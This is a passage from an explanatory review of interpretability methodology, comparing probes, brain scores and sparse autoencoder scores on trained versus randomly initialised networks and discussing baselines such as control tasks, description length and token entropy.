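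The effect also depends on small design choices. When the encoder used the last LSTM state instead of the largest values, the intruder score was 51.1% before training and 52.0% after. A convolutional encoder scored 47.5% on top-level phrases when untrained, well below the average of embeddings, and 77.6% after the same translation training. An untrained score from one architecture is therefore a poor baseline for another.

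Zhang and Bowman randomised the embeddings as well, so nothing in their untrained networks was learned. They probed two-layer LSTMs for part-of-speech tags and for supertags, which are 1,327 finer labels that also describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They then repeated the experiment with fewer labelled sentences. The table compares the first layer of one untrained network with the best layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

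| Labels | Share of the labelled sentences | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

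With all the labels, probes on the language model were 7.0 points more accurate than the lookup table on parts of speech, and probes on the untrained network were 3.8 points more accurate. On supertags, the gains over the lookup table were 21.5 points for the language model and 13.8 for the untrained network. With 1% of the labels, probes on the untrained network were less accurate than the lookup table, while the accuracy of probes on the language model fell by only about two points on parts of speech.

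Zhang and Bowman's explanation was that an untrained network's activations reveal the neighbouring words, so a probe with enough data can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to name a word a few positions away, and the probes were more accurate on untrained networks than on any trained one. This fits the last row of the Conneau table, where translation training cut the word-content score from 88.8% to 58.3%. The result also means that memorising neighbours can't explain why trained networks are better at tagging, because neighbouring words are harder to recover from their activations.

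A trained network can score below an untrained one. When the probe was trained on all the part-of-speech labels, autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input sentence, reached at most 93.1% accuracy, while the untrained network reached 93.7%. With 1% of the labels, the autoencoders scored higher than the untrained network. Whether training seems to have helped can therefore depend on how many labels the probe gets.

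Differences between layers can also appear without training. Earlier work on translation models had found that the first layer is better than the second for part-of-speech tagging. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained LSTMs, with 93.7% accuracy for the first layer and 90.5% for the second, so the pattern may come from the architecture.

### Random baselines for syntax trees

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for dependency trees, which are harder to memorise than a label for each word. A dependency tree links the words of a sentence according to their grammatical relations. In one standard analysis of "The train from Paris was late", the tree links "The" to "train", "train" to "from", "from" to "Paris", "train" to "late", and "was" to "late". "Paris" and "was" are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart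 in the tree.

The structural probe is a single matrix B. For the activations hᵢ and hⱼ of two words, it computes the squared distance

d² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B so that this number is close to the number of links between the two words, for every pair in every training sentence. To score the probe on a new sentence, the researchers connect all its words with the links that give the smallest total predicted distance, then measure the share of true links they recover. Linking each word to the next recovers four of the five true links in the train sentence, but only 48.9% of those in a test set of newspaper text.

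Hewitt and Manning compared the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with a random LSTM layer of the same size on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone scored 26.8%, the random layer 59.8% and the trained layer 77.0%. The best layer of BERT-large scored 82.5%. A second probe, which predicts each word's depth in the tree, found the sentence's root 64.4% of the time on the random layer and 86.5% of the time on the trained layer.

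The random layer was the strongest baseline, scoring 11 points above the baseline that links each word to the next. Its trees were mostly simple variations on that chain. The random network and ELMo had the same embeddings, so the 17-point gap between them is a fair estimate of what ELMo's trained layer added.

When a probe scores higher on a trained layer than on a random network, the layer may have added more than syntax. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on grammatical sentences made of invented words. With one probe, the average score of the three language models tested (BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa) dropped by 15.4 points. With another, BERT's advantage over a baseline shrank by 53%. The probes had apparently relied partly on the meaning of familiar words. Comparison with a random network can't reveal this, because a random network has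 learned neither syntax nor meaning.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may do well on an untrained network partly because the probe itself learned the task. With enough data, a flexible enough probe could learn any task from activations that still contain the whole input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this, for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, without changing the network.

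1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Relabel the whole corpus with these tags. If "late" draws "determiner", it is a determiner in every sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same type on the same activations with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

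No rule of English predicts the new labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. It can do this only for words in its training data. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose words appeared in that data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task:

selectivity = 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

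A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but could memorise far more, so the gain is weak evidence about ELMo. For predicting which word each word depends on, the control labels linked each word to itself, the first word or the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

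Making the probe smaller helped most with tagging. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to ten raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help. In probes with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which would help probes on both the real task and the control task.

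That explanation also shows a weakness of the measure, which is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The probe can only output a word's memorised tag if it can identify the word from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself for the tag. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points less than on real tags, so it looked less selective than the other probes in the comparison, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

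Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to how control tasks assign labels. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The ideal solution to a control task memorises each word's tag and assigns the most common tag to any word it hasn't seen, which is unlike anything that language requires. High selectivity therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising single words, but doesn't rule out that the probe computes the answer in some other way, for example by combining information about several words.

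Controls can also test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Patches using activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Comparing the probes with this control is more informative than comparing them with chance (0.5), because position can't account for the difference.

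### Two different questions

A control task tests how much the probe can memorise by changing the labels while keeping the same network. Replacing the trained weights with untrained ones, with the original labels, tests where the information came from. A probe can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes to detect whether a short text involves ambition, investigation, democracy or envy. When they randomised either the training labels or the tokens fed to the model, accuracy on the original test set fell to around 50%. They took this as evidence that the probes weren't learning the concepts themselves. But for ambition, a probe on the average of Llama-3-8B's token embeddings, before any layer had run, reached 87%. Neither randomisation could have shown that the embeddings already contained most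 of the information needed to detect ambition.

The random-label version is also weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. A probe trained on random labels and tested on real ones will score about 50% on a balanced task however much it has memorised, because the random labels are unrelated to the real ones. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by giving each word a fixed random label, so that memorising the labels improves accuracy on new sentences. Abdelwahab and colleagues' other check is more useful. They compressed the activations until a probe had only 40 weights, which left it little capacity to memorise thousands of texts, and accuracy for ambition was still at least 75% in the three layers of Llama-3-8B they tested.

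Zhang and Bowman's probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the same type that Hewitt and Liang later found so unselective. When trained on 1% of the labels, those probes were still 20 points more accurate at predicting parts of speech from the language model than from the untrained network. Both networks had the same probe, so its capacity to memorise couldn't by itself produce the gap.

### Counting the probe's effort

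Zhang and Bowman's results changed with the amount of data because tags were harder to learn from the untrained network, even where a probe could eventually predict them well. Final accuracy doesn't measure this difficulty, but the score proposed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) does.

Imagine that two people both have the activations for a corpus, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. A label with probability 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.25 costs 2. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any probe. With 45 tags, that costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, for each. Both people then train the same probe on this block, use its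 probabilities to encode the second block, retrain on both blocks, and continue until all the labels are across. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs 40,000 sentences to become accurate pays for all its bad predictions along the way, so L is large even if its final accuracy is excellent. A "variational" version instead adds up the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and the bits needed to correct its errors. A large probe that memorises has to pay for the weights that hold the memorised labels.

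Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a two-layer probe at its default settings. The probe's selectivity was only 4.2. Hewitt and Liang had to adjust a probe's size or training to make it selective. According to Voita and Titov, description length doesn't need such tuning.

The online code seems a better measure than final accuracy for comparing trained and untrained networks, because it combines the whole learning curve into one number. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the gap between the two on parts of speech was about 3 points with all the labels and 20 with 1% of them, so a paper could give quite different impressions depending on which figure it reported. A researcher still has to compute the online code for an untrained network as well to find out what training contributed.

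In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a more radical method that doesn't use correct answers. They trained language models further by reinforcement learning with random rewards and measured how much the models improved. They trained two versions of one model, from before and just after a change in its training data, on the same responses with the same random rewards. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so they can't have taught the task as a probe's labels might. However, the method measures what a model can easily become able to do rather than what a layer's activations contain.

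### BERT and Pythia

The 2018 experiments used LSTMs and convolutional networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes similar comparisons for transformers in three probing experiments, using the Monte Carlo test against random networks. Each experiment uses 100 of these networks in the current version of the paper, up from 20 in the first.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained linear probes to tell positive film-review sentences from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. They trained a separate probe for each layer of the standard version of BERT, averaging the layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the probe on nine tenths of the sentences, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every sentence has been in a test set. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing. But in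 the first version of the paper, none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the 20 random networks, although the trained network's advantage grew in later layers.

A layer passes the usual 0.05 threshold by beating all 20 random networks. If that threshold was used, then for each layer, at least one random network must have done at least as well as the trained one. This result is striking, but I don't take it as evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

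Each probe had 768 weights fitted on only 900 sentences, so its accuracy may have been too noisy to show a moderate advantage.

The second experiment used part-of-speech tags on 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. In the first version's test, only those middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag. As with the LSTMs, training produced a real gain, but a comparison with guessing exaggerates it.

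In the third experiment, on place names, the random networks kept Pythia-160m's trained embeddings. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each name and fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) to predict the coordinates.

The current version of the paper gives an R² of 0.45 for the embeddings and 0.38 for the last random layer, so the random layers lose some of the information that a linear probe can use. The first version gave about 0.12 for the embeddings but described the random layers as decreasing it to 0.38, which is impossible.

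Because of this loss, a trained network could beat the random layers just by preserving what the embeddings already held. A last-layer R² of 0.45, for example, would be 0.07 above theirs. To support the claim that the trained network's layers build up a map of the world, they must score higher than both the random layers and the embeddings. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the embeddings' own score comes from training. Even fully random embeddings might allow some prediction, since places in the same region often share pieces of their names.

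*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends focusing on the trained network's gain over a random one. It also suggests trying a task whose answer a linear probe can't get from the tokens. The probe should then score low on a random network, which would leave more room for training to make a difference.

### Predicting brain activity

Some neuroscientists use language models to predict brain activity, and their method has the same problem as probing. People read or listen to text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain responses. A language model processes the same text, and a ridge regression learns to predict the responses from the model's activations. The brain score is the correlation r between predicted and actual responses on text that the regression hasn't seen. The regression can use whatever information about the text a random network preserves, so a high score doesn't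 necessarily show that the model processes language somewhat as people do.

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) examined why models trained only on computer code also get positive brain scores. One possible explanation is that code teaches abstract structure that language shares. Parra trained 25 small transformers with the GPT-2 design, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. Three more had random weights throughout. The table gives the average correlation across all 12 layers.

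| Brain data | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 243 sentences read in context | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| fMRI, 1,000 separate sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| fMRI, eight spoken stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes on the brain, reading word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The random networks score nearly as high as the code models, so abstract structure can explain little of the code models' scores. They also reach about half of the English models' score on the first dataset and 84% on the second. On the electrode data, training on English did not improve the score.

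The English models' advantage over the code models was statistically significant on the first two datasets. Their advantage over the random networks was about as large, but it wasn't significant after correction for the study's 12 tests (adjusted p = 0.145), probably because there were only three random networks. All five English models beat every random network on both datasets, but with so few networks, even that perfect ordering gives a p-value of only 0.036 before correction. Adding a few more random networks would have taken little extra compute, since they need no training.

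Parra also compared models and brains without fitting a regression, by testing whether pairs of sentences that differ more in the model's activations also differ more in the brain responses. On the 243 sentences, the English models' rank correlation peaked at 0.14. The code models never exceeded 0.07, and the random networks were in the same range. The random networks thus still scored above zero without a fitted readout, but the English models scored twice as high. The result did not hold on a second set of 384 sentences or on the electrode data, where the models trained on machine code had the highest correlations.

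## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A probe can score well on an untrained network partly by memorising the labels people supply. SAEs are trained without labels. To test whether this makes a high auto-interpretability score safer evidence of what a network has learned, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and scored them in the usual way.

The experiments used five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had five versions: the trained network, the step-0 network, a re-randomised network, a re-randomised network that kept the trained embeddings, and the control that gives a token new random noise each time it occurs. The SAEs were trained on residual-stream activations from 100 million tokens of web text. They were TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest entries of z, in this case 32. They had 64 latents per activation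 dimension, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest.

Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote a description of each latent and then scored the descriptions. On Pythia-6.9B, they trained an SAE at every fourth layer, which took about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of the network. At that rate, training SAEs on the 20 random networks needed for the smallest useful Monte Carlo test would take 1,400 hours.

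### Scores by metric, layer and model size

The main score was the AUROC for fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The detection results were similar.

On Pythia-70M, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. In models with up to 410 million parameters, scores fell from the early layers to the late ones, but they did not in Pythia-1B.

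Heap and colleagues also list 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers, with their individual scores. The table gives averages of these scores.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–8 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 12–28 | All 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Step-0 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Re-randomised | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
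| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Control (noise for each token) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Scores vary a lot between latents, so an average over 16 of them is uncertain by about 0.03, and the differences between 0.84, 0.85 and 0.87 are too small to be meaningful. The trained network scored higher than the random ones in early layers and lower in late ones, though this comparison uses only six early and ten late latents per version. If the score measured how much a network had learned, one would expect the opposite pattern.

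The reconstruction scores didn't separate the trained and random networks well either. Explained variance and cosine similarity, which measures how closely the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original activation, were similar for both and often far lower for the control. Reconstruction errors tended to grow from layer to layer in the control, while they shrank in the other versions. Heap and colleagues suggest that the control is hard to reconstruct because Gaussian noise is, in a sense, the least structured input with a given mean and variance. The number of active latents was the same in every version because the SAE's design fixed it at 32.

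Loss recovered is the one standard score that can't be compared at all. It divides by Z − N, the amount by which the network's loss rises when the activations are set to zero. In a trained network this is large, but a random network predicts badly either way. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Suppose that a random network's normal loss N is 10.82, its loss with zeros Z is 10.83, and its loss with the SAE's reconstruction S is 10.825:

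(10.83 − 10.825) / (10.83 − 10.82) = 0.5

If S were 10.84, the score would be −1. The same change of 0.015 would move the score of a trained network with N = 3 and Z = 10 by only 0.002. So a random network's score depends on tiny differences between equally useless predictions.

The match doesn't seem to be due to poorly trained SAEs. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they used ten times as much text on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and when they used between 16 and 128 latents per dimension on Pythia-160M.

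They also made some SAEs worse on purpose. On Pythia-1B, cutting the training text to one million tokens lowered explained variance, and auto-interpretability scores dropped steeply in the later layers, so a low score can be a sign of some kinds of bad SAE. But when they cut the SAE to two latents per dimension, with only four active at once, explained variance and loss recovered became clearly worse while auto-interpretability scores stayed about the same.

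### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected SAEs on random networks to find simpler latents, such as ones that respond to a single word. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. They took the snippets that activate a latent most strongly, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

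Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. Using base-2 logarithms gives an answer in bits.

Suppose a latent is active only on "Paris". All its activation falls on one token, so p = 1 and H = −1 · log₂ 1 = 0. Now suppose another latent responds to French cities, with a total activation of 20 on "Paris", 10 on "Lyon", 5 on "Nice" and 5 on "Lille". The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8:

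H = (1/2)(1) + (1/4)(2) + (1/8)(3) + (1/8)(3) = 1.75 bits

If the latent were equally active on all four cities, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. If its activations totaled 39 on "Paris" and 1 on "Lyon", the entropy would be about 0.17 bits. Weak activity on extra tokens therefore adds little to the entropy.

Heap and colleagues don't state the unit of their entropy values, so the values can be used to compare latents but not to work out how many tokens a latent responds to. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it stayed low, so even in late layers most latents responded to one or a few tokens. In the control it was high in every layer, because tokens had no consistent embedding for a latent to respond to.

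The 16 listed latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B show the same pattern. In the trained network, average entropy was 0.09 in layers 0 to 8 and 0.47 in layers 12 to 28. In the later layers of the three random networks it was between 0.06 and 0.08, and in the control it was 0.53. One latent from layer 24 of the re-randomised network was active only on "vegetables", with an entropy of 0 and a fuzzing score of 0.96. A latent from layer 16 of the trained network had almost the same fuzzing score but an entropy of 0.41. It was active on street numbers in European addresses, such as the 5 in "Seepromenade 5", so it depended on the surrounding words as well as the token.

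Heap and colleagues say that entropy alone doesn't measure how abstract a latent is. The control has high entropy but no meaning. A latent that responds equally to "rise" and "lock" has an entropy of 1 bit, but it combines two unrelated tokens rather than representing a broader concept.

Low entropy can also be misleading. In their one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. Such a latent has an entropy near zero even though its activation depends on context. Entropy would therefore fail to capture some of the structure that training adds.

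Entropy is more informative when combined with the fuzzing score. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy generally had worse scores. In the trained network this relationship was weaker, and some latents had both high entropy and a high score. These latents respond to many different tokens, but a short description can still predict when they activate. Heap and colleagues report that only the trained networks produced such latents.

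### An earlier test on a one-layer transformer

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer transformer, then trained an SAE on the MLP activations of the resulting random network. Unlike re-randomisation, shuffling preserves every value in each matrix.

Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

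They also compared the two networks with three scores:

- **Effects on the output.** Claude, Anthropic's language model, received a description of a latent and had to judge which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.50, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one.
- **Human ratings.** One of the researchers rated latents on a scale up to 14, and the trained network's latents did better. The shuffled network's ratings formed two clusters, one at zero and one above it.
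- **Predicted activity.** Claude used the description to predict how active the latent would be on each token of 60 short snippets, and the score was the rank correlation with its true activity. On this measure, the shuffled network had the higher median.

The first result was inevitable, because shuffling the output weights destroys any sensible relationship between what activates a latent and what it does. The human ratings have the same problem, since raters gave some of the points for sensible effects on the output, and the shuffled network's latents couldn't get those points.

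Bricken and colleagues explained the third result by separating out the single-token latents. They counted a latent as single-token if its top 20 examples all had their strongest activation on the same token. The shuffled network had more of these latents, and they were purer, often responding to the same token even when weakly active, which made their activity very easy to predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, and those from the shuffled network scored about as well as individual neurons that respond to unrelated inputs.

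Heap and colleagues say the 2023 study found that auto-interpretability scores separate random from trained one-layer transformers, and that this fits the larger gap they found for small models. But in that study, the score based on predicting activity, which is the closest to fuzzing, favoured the shuffled network, while human ratings and effects on the output favoured the trained one. Model size therefore isn't needed to reconcile the two studies. If anything, the 2023 study found a more extreme version of the Pythia-6.9B result in a network with only one layer.

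The gap may narrow in the larger Pythia models partly because their SAEs had more latents, but there is little experimental support for this. The SAEs for Pythia-70M had fewer latents than there are tokens in the vocabulary, while those for Pythia-6.9B had about five for every token, enough to give each token its own. Heap and colleagues similarly speculate that scores generally rise because latents become more specific in larger SAEs. But when they cut the SAEs on Pythia-1B from 131,072 latents to 4,096, the auto-interpretability scores stayed about the same.

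### SAEBench's comparison on Pythia-1B

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of tests. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one set on the trained network and another on the step-0 network. They left out tests that don't apply to a random network, such as one that measures whether removing latents erases a network's knowledge of biology.

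| Test | What it measures | Which network's SAEs scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can identify a labelled concept | Trained, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a probe | Trained, clearly |
| KL divergence score | How well the network's predictions survive the SAE's reconstruction | Trained, clearly |
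| Auto-interpretability (detection) | Whether a description predicts where a latent is active | Trained, slightly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing latents for one concept affects only that concept's probe | Random |

Sparse probing tests latents against human-labelled concepts, such as the profession of a biography's subject or the language of a text. It picks the few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then fits a probe to those latents. On the random network, probes on SAE latents did no better than probes on raw coordinates of the residual stream, and sometimes did worse.

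A probe that used the whole residual stream reached 94% on the trained network and 84% on the random one. So the random network's activations held much of the information, but its SAE didn't concentrate it in a few latents. Latents that each respond to a single token would produce this result. A latent for the word "teeth" identifies some dentists' biographies but misses those that don't mention teeth, whereas a probe on the full activations can combine hundreds of such clues.

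Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, the training texts might include only male professors and female nurses, so the probe learns to use gender as well as profession. Researchers then remove the latents most closely related to gender and test the probe on a balanced set. The score is 0 if the probe's accuracy at recognising professions doesn't improve, and 1 if it matches that of a probe trained on profession directly. A high score requires the SAE to represent gender in a few latents that carry little information about profession. The trained network's SAEs scored much higher than the random network's.

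The KL divergence score replaces loss recovered. KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. Let A be the divergence from the network's normal predictions when the activations are set to zero, and R the divergence when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The score is

(A − R) / A

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that changes the network's predictions as much as replacing the activations with zeros does. Unlike loss recovered, it compares the predictions with the network's original predictions rather than with the correct next token, so it can be computed for a network that predicts nothing useful.

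The trained network's SAEs scored higher even though their reconstructions changed the predictions more in absolute terms. In a made-up example, a trained network with A = 8 and R = 0.8 scores 0.9, while a random one with A = 0.02 and R = 0.01 scores 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues expected a gap like this, because a random network's predictions leave little for a good reconstruction to preserve. The result is therefore weak evidence that the trained network's latents are better.

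Targeted probe perturbation was the exception, as SAEs on the random network did better. This test uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as five professions, and removes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is high if that class's probe loses accuracy and the others don't. Karvonen and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the random network's better score, because its probes start from a lower accuracy, which makes changes in accuracy hard to compare.

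That is a fair warning, but it doesn't explain why the random network scored higher. A probe that starts at a lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose, which should lower its score. The random network may have scored higher because its probes rely on a few telltale words. Removing the latents for "dental" and "teeth" would then reduce the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the attorney probe. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, single-token latents can score well even on a test designed to measure whether an SAE separates concepts.

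### Are single-token latents the explanation?

The first version of Heap and colleagues' paper appeared in early 2025 under a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Some readers compared it to the dead salmon study and asked whether SAEs found anything real. Several SAE researchers replied that the scores were the problem.

Leo Gao, who helped popularize TopK SAEs, blamed the way researchers evaluate SAEs. Gao would bet that well-trained SAEs on random networks have much worse latents than those on real language models. Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, gave a more specific reason. SAEs on random networks still find single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe because "active on this token" predicts their activations almost perfectly. Riggs pointed out that all three example latents from random networks in the paper's appendix were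 of this kind. Another participant reported that Adam Karvonen, who co-led SAEBench, accepted the results as valid but thought the auto-interpretability pipeline partly explained them.

The current version of the paper has more examples, and they support Riggs. One appendix shows three latents from each of the three random Pythia-6.9B networks. Each latent is active on the same token in every example shown, such as "trainers" for one latent and "papers" for another.

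The 16 latents listed for each network allow a better test, because each has both an entropy and a fuzzing score. The table splits them at an arbitrary entropy cutoff of 0.2 and combines the three random networks.

| Network | Average score, entropy up to 0.2 | Average score, entropy above 0.2 | Average score, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.94 (6 latents) | 0.80 (10 latents) | 0.85 (16 latents) |
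| Random | 0.87 (45 latents) | 0.69 (3 latents) | 0.86 (48 latents) |

The trained network scored higher in both groups, but its overall average was no higher because most of its latents were in the harder group, while nearly all the random networks' latents were in the easier one. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found in every group disappears when the groups are combined. Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated out single-token latents, although their trained network had a clear advantage only among the remaining latents.

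The size of each gap is very uncertain because there are so few latents, and the random networks' average for high-entropy latents comes from only three. The difference in the share of high-entropy latents is much clearer, at 10 of 16 for the trained network and 3 of 48 for the random ones. The entropy data therefore support Riggs's explanation for the matching averages. They also fit Gao's prediction, though entropy doesn't directly measure quality.

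An SAE on a trained model had produced a latent that tracks a token's position in the text, and Riggs also argued that a random transformer would never yield one. Nobody has tested this prediction, and Heap and colleagues didn't look for such latents in their experiments.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their trained network may have scored slightly higher than the random one partly because SAEBench used detection rather than fuzzing. But Heap and colleagues also tried detection and found the same similarity between trained and random networks, so the choice of task probably doesn't matter much.

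A more serious problem is that the descriptions can miss what a latent's examples have in common. One latent from layer 28 of the trained Pythia-6.9B has five examples, all about Procter & Gamble. The language model described it as responding to short fragments of words, often function words, and this description scored 0.71. A person would probably have written a better description and given it a higher score.

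Bad descriptions can also score well. A latent from the re-randomised network was active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". Its description was "Polite expressions of gratitude", yet it scored 0.95. Another was active on the end of "daunted", "vaunted" and "haunted", but was described as responding to the letters "ol". It scored 0.93. It isn't clear why these descriptions scored so well. Perhaps the scorer can sometimes guess which marks are right by noticing that the same fragment is marked in several snippets. If so, single-token latents would benefit most, and their high scores wouldn't even show that their descriptions were correct.

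Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the description. They show a person or a language model five snippets, four of which activate a latent, and ask which one doesn't belong. Guessing is right 20% of the time. People averaged 64% on 105 latents, and a language model's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. A good latent can no longer score poorly because of a bad description. But the test would still favor single-token latents, because the odd one out is obvious when four snippets have "vegetables" marked and the fifth has something else.

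None of the replies disputes Heap and colleagues' main conclusion that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. The single-token explanation helps explain the random networks' scores, but it also counts against some results from trained networks. In layers 0 to 8 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, the listed latents had an average entropy of 0.09, the same as in the step-0 network. Many of the latents that researchers find in early layers may likewise respond to little more than a single token.

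## Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on untrained networks. Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained network and set parts of the SAE at random. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score is weak evidence that training found the right values for those parts.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether fully trained SAEs recover features when the right answer is known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, then made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. The SAEs had favourable settings, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular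 ones.)

They compared TopK with three other kinds of SAE. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries of z across a batch of activations, so some activations get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested sets of latents, each of which can reconstruct activations on its own.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its strict limit on active latents.

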